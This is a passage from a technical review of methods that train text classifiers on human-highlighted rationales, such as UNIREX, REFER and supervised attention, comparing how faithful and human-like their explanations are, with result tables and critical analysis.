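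A highlight can pass without being informative, though. The word "nice" would pass in the book holder example, and an empty highlight would pass for "no attack" if the model predicts that label from an empty page. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that many highlights can pass and suggest using contrasts to find informative ones. The user picks another label and a highlight that seems to support it. If the predictor gives that label to the highlight, a search finds the shortest addition that restores the original decision. For a news story about a flaw in Siemens phones, the model wrongly chose "science and technology" over "business". It chose "business" when the headline was removed, but adding back just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline restored "science and technology".

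### What each design guarantees

A close match with human highlights does not strengthen any of the guarantees below. Under every design, the predictor may rely on just one of the selected words, and the selection may leave out good evidence.

| Design | What it guarantees | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mask, predictor trained on the selector's masks | With the mask fixed, changing a dropped word cannot change the label | The mask reveals the label, and dropped words determine the selection |
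| Hard mask, predictor trained on human highlights | The same | The predictor uses annotators' marking habits as a clue to the label |
| Hard mask, predictor trained on random masks | The same, and the training masks contained no code for the label | Dropped words determine the selection |
| Hard mask with the same positions for every text | The same, and the choice of positions carries no information | The selection misses most of the evidence |
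| Soft mask or importance embeddings at test time | Nothing about unselected words | Any word in the text affects the label directly |
| Predict-select-verify | The predictor gives the same label from the highlight alone as from the full text | Words outside the highlight caused the decision |

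## Whether fitting human highlights costs faithfulness

For a fixed classifier, moving the rationale towards human highlights will usually make it less faithful. In the horror-film example, "lacks cohesion" looks more sensible than "horror", but it is a worse account of a prediction that relied on "horror". Training can avoid this loss of faithfulness only if it also changes the classifier to rely on the words people mark.

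Most experiments on this question use classifiers that read the whole text and produce a rationale alongside the label, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to them directly.

### How UNIREX combines the two goals

UNIREX, the method from Chan and colleagues, trains a classifier and a selector together. The classifier reads the whole text even at test time, so UNIREX is not a select-then-predict model, and any word can affect the label. The selector gives each token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form the rationale. The training objective has four parts:

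$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}+\alpha_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}+\alpha_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plaus}}$$

The task loss is the classifier's cross-entropy on the full text. The last term is the usual highlight loss, applied to the selector's scores. The two in the middle are the faithfulness losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}}=\max\big(-m_c,\ \ell(x)-\ell(x\setminus r)\big)+m_c$$

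$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{suff}}=\max\big(-m_s,\ \ell(r)-\ell(x)\big)+m_s$$

Here $\ell(x)$, $\ell(r)$ and $\ell(x\setminus r)$ are the classifier's cross-entropy for the correct label given the full text, only the rationale, and the text without the rationale, respectively. Chan and colleagues use the correct label because the predicted one keeps changing during training.

Suppose the cross-entropy is 0.1 on the full text and 0.3 without the rationale, and the margin $m_c$ is 0.5. The comprehensiveness loss is then 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.3. If the cross-entropy without the rationale rises to 0.6 or more, the loss is 0. Without the margin, the classifier could keep lowering the total loss by doing ever worse without the rationale. The sufficiency loss rewards the classifier for doing well on the rationale alone. Chan and colleagues average both losses over ERASER's five deletion levels.

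In one version of UNIREX, the selector and the classifier are separate networks. Picking the top-scoring tokens has no useful gradient, so the faithfulness losses train only the classifier and the highlight loss trains only the selector. The classifier therefore learns to use the words that the selector picks, but the selector gets no training signal about which words the classifier uses. In the other version, the two share an encoder, which all four losses train.

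### Results on short film-review snippets

The table gives the results on SST. The baseline, integrated gradients, scores tokens for an existing classifier by adding up the gradients at several steps between a blank input and the real text. More steps make the scores more accurate.

| Rationale and training | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps, ordinary classifier | 0.119 | 0.258 | 0.499 | 93.8% |
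| Integrated gradients, 1,000 steps, ordinary classifier | 0.278 | 0.195 | 0.586 | 93.8% |
| Selector with highlight loss only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.844 | 94.9% |
| Integrated gradients, 3 steps, with faithfulness losses | 0.292 | 0.171 | 0.481 | 93.0% |
| Selector with all losses, separate encoders | 0.319 | 0.167 | 0.858 | 93.8% |
| Selector with all losses, shared encoder | 0.302 | 0.113 | 0.826 | 93.7% |

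With the highlight loss alone, the selector is clearly less faithful than integrated gradients run with 1,000 steps. The selector seems slightly more faithful in Chan and colleagues' main comparison, but there they ran integrated gradients with only three steps, to keep the amount of computation similar across methods. The selector and the classifier do not influence each other in this setting, so the selector only picks out human-like evidence in an ordinary classifier. The classifier relies most on other evidence, so fitting highlights reduces faithfulness here.

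Adding the faithfulness losses reverses most or all of the drop in faithfulness. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.142 to 0.319 and sufficiency improves from 0.255 to 0.167, while AUPRC stays about the same. The result is about as faithful as gradients that received the same losses without any highlights. By these measures, a classifier on SST can learn to depend on human-like evidence while losing about one point of accuracy. UNIREX's advantage over 1,000-step gradients is less certain, because its comprehensiveness has a standard deviation of 0.090 across runs, but it is more than 2,000 times faster.

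Chan and colleagues also tried to make the classifier's own gradients match the highlights. AUPRC did not improve (0.476, versus 0.481 without the highlight loss), and adding a small trainable network on top of the gradients raised it only to 0.548. They explain that a formula for scoring tokens has no parameters of its own to train. The full method's high AUPRC therefore comes from the selector and does not show that the classifier reasons more like a human.

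### Human highlights as the rationale

Chan and colleagues used the faithfulness losses to train the classifier on four fixed kinds of rationale, to separate the effect of the chosen words from the selector's ability to learn.

| Rationale used in training and testing | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.171 |
| Human highlights | 0.232 | 0.249 |
| The words people did not highlight | 0.242 | 0.357 |
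| Random words | 0.171 | 0.327 |

On SST, human highlights were less faithful than gradients even though the classifier was trained to rely on the highlights. This is the most direct sign of a trade-off there, but part of the gap may be an artefact of the test. Highlights mark words as in or out without ranking them, so when the test keeps only the top 5% of tokens, the choice among the marked words is arbitrary. Gradients rank the most influential word first. UNIREX's selector also ranks words, which may be why it was more faithful than the highlights it was trained on.

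The design of the selector's head, the final part that turns the encoder's output into token scores, also matters. When Chan and colleagues replaced a single linear layer with a network of three large layers in the shared-encoder version, AUPRC rose from 0.826 to 0.845, but sufficiency worsened from 0.113 to 0.154. They interpret this as a trade-off between plausibility and faithfulness. Comprehensiveness, the other faithfulness score, barely changed (0.302 to 0.295), so the evidence for the trade-off comes only from sufficiency.

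The two scores can also conflict. Training on the comprehensiveness loss without the sufficiency loss gave the best comprehensiveness (0.350) but poor sufficiency (0.310). Training on the sufficiency loss alone gave a comprehensiveness of 0.166 and a sufficiency of 0.152. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats such conflicts as a general problem and adds a third criterion, infidelity, which checks whether token scores correctly predict how the output changes when the input does. Whether fitting human highlights reduces faithfulness can therefore depend on the criterion used.

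### The cost is larger on longer texts

On the other four datasets, the results range from no visible cost to a large one. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Gradients with faithfulness losses | Selector with highlight loss only | All losses, separate encoders | All losses, shared encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.505 / 0.122 | 0.024 / 0.238 | 0.283 / 0.216 | 0.313 / 0.213 |
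| MultiRC | 0.505 / −0.071 | 0.127 / 0.322 | 0.135 / 0.165 | 0.198 / 0.171 |
| CoS-E | 0.297 / 0.286 | 0.180 / 0.390 | 0.293 / 0.321 | 0.390 / 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | 0.330 / 0.383 | 0.311 / 0.371 | 0.335 / 0.346 | 0.353 / 0.356 |

The selectors trained with all losses are as faithful as gradients on e-SNLI, but far less faithful on Movie Reviews and MultiRC, which have much longer texts. Full-length reviews repeat their opinions, which would explain why deleting human-like evidence barely affected an ordinary classifier on Movie Reviews (0.024). To depend on that evidence, the classifier would have to learn to ignore good evidence elsewhere in the review. Gradients avoid this problem because they can pick out whichever words the classifier relies on.

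The gradient method in this comparison has neither highlights nor a trained selector, so the large loss of faithfulness on long texts could come partly from the selector. Chan and colleagues report a plausibility score (token F1) of about 0.89 on Movie Reviews, higher than the 0.80 that DeYoung and colleagues found for human annotators, so the two studies may have used different highlights or processed them differently.

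### Selectors that hide the rest of the text

Chan and colleagues also trained two select-then-predict models on highlights. FRESH+P trains a selector on the highlights and then trains a predictor on the selected tokens. A2R+P adds the highlight loss to the two-predictor method from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics*.

Adding human highlights had no clear effect on the faithfulness of FRESH or A2R on SST. Both models have a sufficiency of 0 because their predictors use only the rationale, so comprehensiveness is more informative. Adding highlights changed it from 0.219 to 0.175 for FRESH and from 0.283 to 0.290 for A2R, and both changes are well within the variation between runs.

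Their predictions were poor, however. FRESH+P has the same AUPRC and token F1 as UNIREX's highlight-only selector on all five datasets, so the two probably share a selector and differ in whether the classifier can read the rest of the text. FRESH+P, which hides the rest, had an accuracy of 79.0% on SST, compared with 94.9% for UNIREX. On CoS-E, FRESH+P had 20.4%, about what random guessing among five answers would give, and UNIREX had 64.1%. A2R+P did little better than FRESH+P, with 81.3% on SST and 20.9% on CoS-E.

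Hiding text does not have to reduce task performance this much. The best hard-mask model that Carton and colleagues trained on MultiRC was more accurate than a BERT classifier given the full text, while FRESH+P and A2R+P had F1 scores of only 0.38 and 0.41 on that dataset. The baselines in the UNIREX study were probably weak examples of the design.

### Could people tell what the model predicted?

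In a user study, Chan and colleagues gave five annotators 50 SST snippets with a rationale marked in each. The annotators guessed whether the model had predicted a positive or negative label. In a second task, they saw the prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the rationale supported it. All rationales for a snippet were the same length as the human highlight.

| Rationale shown | Correct guesses | Support for the prediction (1–5) |
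|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – |
| Human highlight | 81.2% | 4.00 |
| UNIREX, separate encoders, all losses | 83.6% | 3.96 |
| UNIREX, gradients, all losses | 72.0% | 3.26 |
| A2R+P | 41.2% | 2.97 |

In the first two rows, a guess counted as correct if it matched the true label, since no model was involved. A2R+P did worst even though its AUPRC of 0.856 was almost the same as UNIREX's. For the snippet "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description", A2R+P produced a rationale much like the human one but predicted "positive", and annotators gave it the lowest possible rating. A2R+P is faithful by construction, so the predictor had received those words, but they still misled readers about what it did with them.

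The 41.2% figure probably exaggerates the problem. If people mostly recognised the true sentiment, they should have matched the predictions of a model with 81.3% accuracy about four times in five. The 50 snippets, or the trained copy of the model used in the study, must have been unusually bad for A2R+P. People guessed the model's prediction best when no rationale was marked, perhaps because the sentiment of a short snippet is obvious. The annotators also agreed only slightly in their ratings.

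### Letting faithfulness train the selector

UNIREX's separate selector learns only from highlights. *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) also trains its selector on the faithfulness losses by passing them back through the choice of tokens. To do this, it compares the tokens the selector picked with those it would have picked if its scores had moved in the direction that lowers the loss. If the token "five" is narrowly left out but would have lowered the loss, the difference between the two selections becomes a signal to raise its score.

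REFER gives a cleaner comparison than UNIREX, because the same selector can train with or without highlights.

| Dataset | Losses added to the task loss | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | AUPRC | Label score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Faithfulness | 0.305 | 0.000 | 0.596 | 90.7 |
| e-SNLI | Highlights | 0.313 | 0.177 | 0.841 | 87.8 |
| e-SNLI | Both | 0.309 | 0.040 | 0.871 | 91.1 |
| CoS-E | Faithfulness | 0.280 | 0.000 | 0.669 | 63.2 |
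| CoS-E | Highlights | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.768 | 61.4 |
| CoS-E | Both | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.739 | 64.2 |

The label score is F1 for e-SNLI and accuracy for CoS-E, both in per cent. On e-SNLI, adding highlights to the faithfulness losses greatly improved AUPRC while barely worsening the other scores. On CoS-E, it improved AUPRC by only 0.07 and cut comprehensiveness by more than half. The questions in CoS-E often don't contain the reason for the answer, so a model that has to rely on the marked words may be relying on weak evidence. When Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the weights of the two kinds of loss on CoS-E, they also found that plausibility and faithfulness were slightly inversely related.

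A sufficiency of exactly zero on both datasets is surprising when some of the rationales are only a word or two long. It is also odd that comprehensiveness on CoS-E was lower with both kinds of loss than with highlights alone. The tables don't include variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. According to the abstract, REFER beat earlier methods by 3% on CoS-E in a combined score for faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy, but in the paper's table UNIREX is slightly ahead, at 0.813 to REFER's 0.808.

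Ghasemi Madani and Minervini then compared correct and incorrect predictions. Sufficiency was 0.049 when the model was right and 0.157 when it was wrong, while token F1 fell only from 0.80 to 0.70. They conclude that the model does not rely strongly on the human-like words when it makes a mistake. Comprehensiveness hardly changed (0.331 and 0.306), so those words still affected the wrong predictions but did not account for them on their own. The rationale would therefore be least reliable when the model is wrong, which is when a user most needs it.

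### Changing the classifier but not the explainer

In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) use no selector. They train only the classifier on human highlights, then explain it with LIME, a standard method that deletes random words and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. They argue that this answers Jacovi and Goldberg's ethical objection to pursuing plausibility, because the explainer isn't trained to match human highlights, so if its explanations look more human, the classifier must have changed.

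Their extra loss gives the classifier the human highlight and a few random selections from the same text, and rewards it for supporting the correct label more strongly from the highlight:

$$-\log\frac{e^{g(h)}}{e^{g(h)}+\sum_j e^{g(r_j)}}$$

Here $g$ is the classifier's raw score for the correct label, $h$ is the highlighted text and the $r_j$ are the random selections. With two random selections, the loss is about 1.10 when the highlight and both selections score the same, and about 0.24 when the highlight scores 2 and the random selections score 0.

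Resck and colleagues trained a series of models, varying the balance between this loss and the ordinary one, then picked a good compromise for each dataset by hand. The table shows how the chosen model differs from the original. They reverse the sign of sufficiency, so a positive number is an improvement in every column. TSE is a set of tweets labelled by sentiment, and DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small versions of BERT.

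| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +0.011 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +0.025 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| HateXplain | Word-based logistic regression | −9.35 | +0.070 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Movie Reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.005 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| Movie Reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.004 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
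| Movie Reviews | Word-based logistic regression | +0.56 | +0.009 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| TSE | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +0.013 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| TSE | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.006 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| TSE | Word-based logistic regression | +0.24 | +0.004 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Comprehensiveness fell in six of the nine cases, but usually by very little. Resck and colleagues conclude that their method makes explanations more plausible while keeping them faithful. However, the gains in plausibility are also small, except for one that came with a loss of more than nine points of accuracy. They chose the models after looking at test results, which makes the trade-off look better than it is. For the language models, they used the method to train only the final classification layer, which limits how far the classifier could change.

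The large improvements in sufficiency are less impressive than they look, because the extra loss trains the classifier to predict the right label from a highlight alone, which is close to what sufficiency measures. The loss does not reward comprehensiveness, which did not improve.

In the tests by Muscato and colleagues, where highlights guided attention, the model that best matched human highlights was not always less faithful either. On the Portuguese comments, the model with the highest token F1 (0.745) also had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On HateXplain, the model with the highest token F1 had the best sufficiency, but another had better comprehensiveness.

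### Has the model only learned to pass the test?

UNIREX and REFER train on nearly the same quantities that are later used to evaluate them. A classifier can lower the comprehensiveness loss by relying more on the rationale, or by learning to make less confident predictions whenever words are missing from the text. The second approach is similar to using the detector that Hsia and colleagues built.

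Chan and colleagues' results with random words suggest that some of this happens in ordinary training. A classifier trained with random rationales had a comprehensiveness of 0.171, above the 0.119 of three-step gradients on an ordinary classifier, although random words explain nothing. Its sufficiency was worse, at 0.327. A classifier that treats all incomplete texts alike cannot satisfy both losses, so to get the full method's better scores, it must distinguish the rationale from the rest of the text. It might do so because it uses the words in the rationale, or because it has learned what a rationale looks like.

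Chan and colleagues argue that the faithfulness is genuine because it transfers. They measured the faithfulness of models trained on SST on five other datasets, without further training. Each table cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Dataset | Task | Gradients, ordinary classifier | Random words, faithfulness losses | UNIREX, separate encoders, all losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Sentiment | 0.069 / 0.219 | 0.127 / 0.305 | 0.265 / 0.097 |
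| Amazon | Sentiment | 0.076 / 0.224 | 0.120 / 0.286 | 0.232 / 0.098 |
| Stormfront | Hate speech | 0.135 / 0.245 | 0.150 / 0.297 | 0.167 / 0.115 |
| OffenseEval | Offensive language | 0.097 / 0.244 | 0.101 / 0.249 | 0.140 / 0.087 |
| SemEval2018 | Irony | 0.128 / 0.248 | 0.124 / 0.258 | 0.149 / 0.102 |

UNIREX has the best scores of the three on every dataset, even where the classifier performs very poorly, as on Stormfront (F1 of about 0.10). So the model has not merely memorised which words matter in SST. But the transfer test uses the same scores, and a model that had learned to treat incomplete texts differently would also do so on new topics. On the three unfamiliar tasks, UNIREX's lead in comprehensiveness over training with random words is small, between 0.017 and 0.039. Its lead in sufficiency holds up much better.

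A stronger test would check whether the model behaves differently on complete texts. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini reported one such test for REFER, which they trained on e-SNLI with and without the highlight and faithfulness losses. They evaluated it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to fool models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share words. The extra losses improved both faithfulness scores, lowering sufficiency from 0.305 to 0.071 and raising comprehensiveness from 0.272 to 0.320, but accuracy slipped from 67.1% to 66.1%. If the model had stopped relying on shared words and started using the evidence people mark, it should have made fewer of these mistakes, so the results show no sign of that change.

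Researchers can also score tokens with an explanation method that wasn't used in training. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) did this for classifiers trained to produce human-like token scores, and found that the scores from these other methods changed little or not at all.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) compared agreement with human highlights against circuit retention, which reflects how well a small part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole. The two measures did not rise and fall together. RoBERTa models matched people best but often had weak circuit retention, while several BERT models showed the opposite pattern. Because the comparison is across different models, it cannot show that training on highlights caused the difference. Weak circuit retention also does not rule out that a network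 relies on exactly the words people mark, since it could spread its computation over many internal parts.

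## Supervising attention weights instead of a selection mask

Attention weights set how much the vector at each position contributes to a network's summary of the text, and they add up to 1. Attention supervision is an extra loss that pushes these weights towards the words annotators highlighted:

$$\mathcal{L}=\ell(y,\hat y)+\lambda\,D(a,\tilde h)$$

The first term is the usual prediction loss, $a$ stands for the attention weights, and $D$ measures how far they are from a target $\tilde h$. A simple target divides the weight equally among the highlighted tokens. If an annotator highlights "five friends" in "she has five friends", the target is 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5.

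The choice of $D$ affects which attention patterns the network learns. The table compares two patterns with that target.

| Weights on "she", "has", "five", "friends" | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.055 | 1.41 |
| 0.4, 0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 1.20 |

Absolute error is the same for the two patterns, and squared error is slightly lower for the first. Cross-entropy is lower for the second, because it heavily penalises a low weight on a highlighted word such as "friends".

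Attention weights are easier to train than a selection mask. They are continuous, so gradients pass through them without a workaround, and the classifier can't end up with an empty text.

### A low weight does not remove a word

A hard mask replaces a dropped word with a blank, whereas an attention weight of 0.02 still lets through a fiftieth of the word's vector. Even a weight of 0 does not remove the word from a network like BERT, because each attention head computes its own weights. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a loss on one head leaves the other 143 unconstrained.

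Jain and colleagues' objection that each vector can carry information from other words also applies here. In the film review that the model classified as negative because of "Iran", supervision could train a head to put all its weight on "disappointed", but that word's vector may contain information about "Iran".

### Early studies

*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang et al., 2018) argues that raw human highlights are a poor target for attention. Highlights mark each word as either relevant or not, annotators disagree about what to mark, and they don't mark text with a particular network in mind. In one hotel review, an annotator highlighted all of "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom". A classifier gains more from attending to "cleanest", "clean", "rooms" and "bathroom" than to "so" and "was".

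Bao and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to convert highlights into attention weights. They trained it on beer reviews, using highlights from Lei and colleagues' selector, because there were enough labels for a classifier to learn good attention on its own. Bao and colleagues then applied the network to hotel reviews, with 200 labelled and highlighted examples per aspect, and trained a hotel classifier to match the converted weights. They also ran the experiment within beer reviews, learning the conversion on two aspects and applying it to the third. The table gives the average accuracy over three aspects.

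| What the attention was trained to match | Beer reviews | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Human highlights | 75.4% | 85.2% |
| Weights converted from human highlights | 77.6% | 88.4% |
| Attention of a classifier trained on many more labels | 78.0% | 90.0% |

Raw highlights added 3 points on beer reviews but only 0.3 on hotel reviews. The converted weights did much better on both. On hotel reviews, the raw highlights were also farther from the attention in the last row (cosine distance 0.52 to 0.59) than the converted weights were (0.24 to 0.31). So the attention that helped these classifiers most did not closely resemble what people marked.

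Without highlights, a classifier needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews on the three hotel aspects to match the accuracy that Bao and colleagues reached with 200 highlighted reviews. They estimate that highlighting roughly doubles the cost of annotation, so those 200 would cost about as much as 400 reviews with labels only. This leaves out the labelled beer reviews that the method also needs.

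In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney tested whether supervised attention produces better explanations for people. They compared two versions of Zhang and colleagues' sentence-weighting network, one trained with human highlights and one without. They chose 166 film reviews that both versions classified correctly. For each review, crowdworkers saw the predicted label and each version's three highest-weighted sentences, and picked the set that supported the label better.

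The workers preferred the supervised version's sentences for 43% of the reviews and the unsupervised version's for 20%, and judged the two equal for 36%. The unsupervised version often picked sentences that summarised the plot, while the supervised one picked opinions such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking". The workers still preferred the unsupervised version's sentences to three random ones, by 57% to 16%. The supervised version's accuracy was 90.0% and the unsupervised version's was 88.5%, a difference of three reviews out of 200. Both figures come from the best of several training runs.

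This study measured plausibility, because the workers judged how well the sentences supported a label, not whether the network had used them. When both versions misclassified a review, the supervised one tended to pick sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unsupervised one more often picked sentences that supported the correct label. Strout and colleagues had too few such reviews to be sure of this pattern. If it holds, supervised attention would make some mistakes harder for readers to notice.

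Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, worked on identifying the sentiment that one party in a text expresses towards another. Their initial model performed reasonably well, but its attention often missed the words that conveyed the sentiment. Training the attention on concise human highlights improved performance by 4 to 8 points on every task they defined. By their own measures, the training also made the attention faithful, which it had not been before.

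*Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) applied attention supervision to natural language inference, the task e-SNLI covers. According to Kamp and colleagues, whose own results with the method were mixed, it improved predictions both on text like the training data and on text from other sources. Researchers have often assumed that such improvements come from the classifier relying more on the highlighted words.

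### Supervised Rational Attention

Eilertsen and colleagues apply the method to hate speech in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They call their version Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). BERT adds a marker to the start of every text, and the classifier predicts the label from the marker's final vector. SRA supervises the attention weights from this marker to each token in a single attention head, head 7 of layer 8 (counting from 0, so the ninth of twelve layers).

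The attention loss is a mean squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(a_t-h_t)^2$$

The weights $a_t$ sum to 1 over the $L$ tokens of the post, and $h_t$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators who highlighted the post marked token $t$. The full objective is the prediction loss plus 10 times the attention loss, which applies only to posts that are labelled offensive or hateful and have highlights.

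This loss usually can't reach zero, because weights that sum to 1 cannot equal 1 on several tokens. For a post with 23 tokens, 5 of them highlighted, which is close to the average for HateXplain, the loss is about 0.14 if the five highlighted tokens share the attention equally, 0.17 if one highlighted token gets all of it, and 0.26 if one unhighlighted token does. Moving attention from unhighlighted to highlighted tokens therefore lowers the loss much more than spreading it across all the highlighted ones. This may be why SRA's token precision on HateXplain was 0.937 while its recall was only 0.579.

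The table compares SRA with the models Mathew and colleagues trained when they introduced HateXplain. All the explanations in it come from attention weights.

| Model | Span F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, unsupervised | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 | 62.1% |
| Recurrent network, supervised | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 | 62.9% |
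| BERT, unsupervised | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 69.0% |
| BERT, older supervision | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 | 69.8% |
| BERT, SRA | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 69.6% |

SRA's span F1 is about four times that of unsupervised BERT, and its accuracy is almost the same. But its AUPRC is slightly lower, so it is no better at ranking highlighted tokens above the rest.

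Eilertsen and colleagues took the other rows from the earlier paper, where the BERT attention comes from the final layer. When they trained their own model without the attention loss, their chosen head had a span F1 of 0.019 and a token F1 of 0.122. An attention loss weight of 0.05 raised span F1 to 0.397, and a weight of 100 raised it to 0.572. Macro F1, the average label F1 across the three classes, stayed between 0.669 and 0.694 with no clear trend.

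The choice of which head to supervise made little difference. Span F1 ranged from 0.528 to 0.551 across the twelve heads of layer 8, and supervising the average of all heads in any layer from 6 to 11 gave similar results. Eilertsen and colleagues present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it would also be expected if any head could learn to mark the words people mark while the rest of the network classified as before.

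One test post compares letting in refugees to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. SRA moved the head's attention to the words of the comparison, which the annotators had marked, and raised the predicted probability of hate speech from 7% to 39%. The post is labeled hate speech, but the models with and without SRA both classified it as offensive.

The evidence is mixed on whether SRA's explanations are more faithful, as Eilertsen and colleagues describe them. On HateXplain, sufficiency improved from 0.057 with unsupervised BERT to −0.013 with SRA, but comprehensiveness worsened slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417. On the Portuguese comments in HateBRXplain, SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454. LIME, an explanation method that deletes random words, scored 0.909 for a classifier built on the same pretrained model without attention supervision. The comparison is rough because the LIME figure comes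 from a sample of offensive comments, but it suggests that SRA's classifier also relies on words that the supervised head does not pick out.

Span F1 on HateXplain seems as insensitive to the quality of the training highlights as token F1. When Muscato and colleagues trained SRA on randomly sampled tokens, its span F1 was 0.557, higher than the 0.539 it reached with majority highlights. On the Portuguese comments, training on random tokens lowered span F1 as expected, from 0.716 to 0.373.

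### Why the older supervised BERT matched people less well

Mathew and colleagues supervised attention with the cross-entropy between the attention weights and the soft average of the annotators' highlights, and gave this loss a weight of 100. This improved their recurrent network's agreement with the human highlights from 0.643 to 0.841 AUPRC but reduced BERT's from 0.778 to 0.626.

Supervising BERT's final layer probably didn't cause the drop, since SRA supervised the same layer and had a span F1 of 0.537. Mathew and colleagues turned weights into a hard selection by keeping the top five tokens, but that step probably didn't cause the drop either, because AUPRC doesn't depend on it and also fell.

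A more likely cause is how Mathew and colleagues treated normal posts, which make up about 40% of the posts with an agreed label. They trained the model to spread its attention evenly across each one. The model therefore has to classify a post as normal or not before it can distribute its attention correctly, and when that classification is uncertain, the best compromise is a flatter distribution. SRA avoids this problem by leaving normal posts out of the attention loss. But the treatment of normal posts can't be the whole explanation, because the recurrent network had the same target and improved.

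Mathew and colleagues also chose their settings by how well the models predicted labels, though they note that a developer could choose them by explanation quality instead. The settings that worked best for BERT's label predictions may have worked poorly for its attention. Their unsupervised BERT was also unusually hard to beat, with a token F1 of 0.497 compared with 0.122 for the unsupervised head in the SRA study. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

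### Do the classifiers rely on the highlighted words?

Better agreement between attention and highlights does not show that a classifier relies more on the highlighted words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz tested this reliance in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* with explanation methods not used in training.

They trained a version of RoBERTa on the film-review snippets in SST, with 15 random seeds per setting. They supervised the average attention over all heads in the top layer, using mean absolute error as the extra loss. They also tried supervising attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of every layer to estimate how information flows through the network.

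The first three numeric columns show how well each method's scores match the highlights on SST. Each number is the chance, in per cent, that a highlighted token scores higher than an unhighlighted one, so random scores would give 50. ALTI and DecompX trace how much each token contributes across all layers, and neither was used in training. The last two columns give label F1 on SST and on Movie Reviews, which the models never trained on.

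| Training | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1, SST | F1, Movie Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Top-layer attention supervised | 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Top-layer attention supervised, close match required | 87.6 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
| Rollout supervised | 37.0 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 92.7 |
| Rollout supervised, close match required | 63.2 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

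Supervising top-layer attention greatly improved that layer's match with the highlights. ALTI attributions matched the highlights only slightly better than before, and DecompX attributions did not improve. When Ferreira and colleagues looked at attention layer by layer, only the top layer had changed. They conclude that training reduces the loss by changing the layer the loss measures, while the layers below continue to use words outside the highlights.

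Rollout is harder to satisfy in this way because it covers every layer. Under ordinary training, supervising rollout changed almost nothing, including rollout's own match with the highlights, which went from 27.9 to 28.7. The network kept its label performance and left the attention loss high. Ferreira and colleagues therefore set a limit on that loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}(\theta)\le b$$

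where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $b$ is close to the lowest value they could reach by training on the attention loss alone. With this limit on rollout, every explanation method they tried moved towards the highlights, so the classifier probably did come to rely on them more. But label F1 fell by about 1.5 to 3.3 points on SST and on all four sets of reviews from other sources.

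Ordinary supervision of top-layer attention, by contrast, improved average F1 on all four of those sets but hardly changed what the classifier relied on. The gain was largest on Movie Reviews, at 2.1 points, mainly because fewer training runs turned out badly. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on highlighted words probably doesn't explain why supervised models are more robust.

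The drop in accuracy may be specific to SST, whose highlights leave out words that models need, so a classifier forced to depend on the highlights should do worse. The drop could be smaller on a dataset such as Evidence Inference, where the marked passages usually contain the answer. The study also covers just one task and one pretrained network. The finding that a network can satisfy the attention loss in its top layer alone depends much less on the quality of the highlights.

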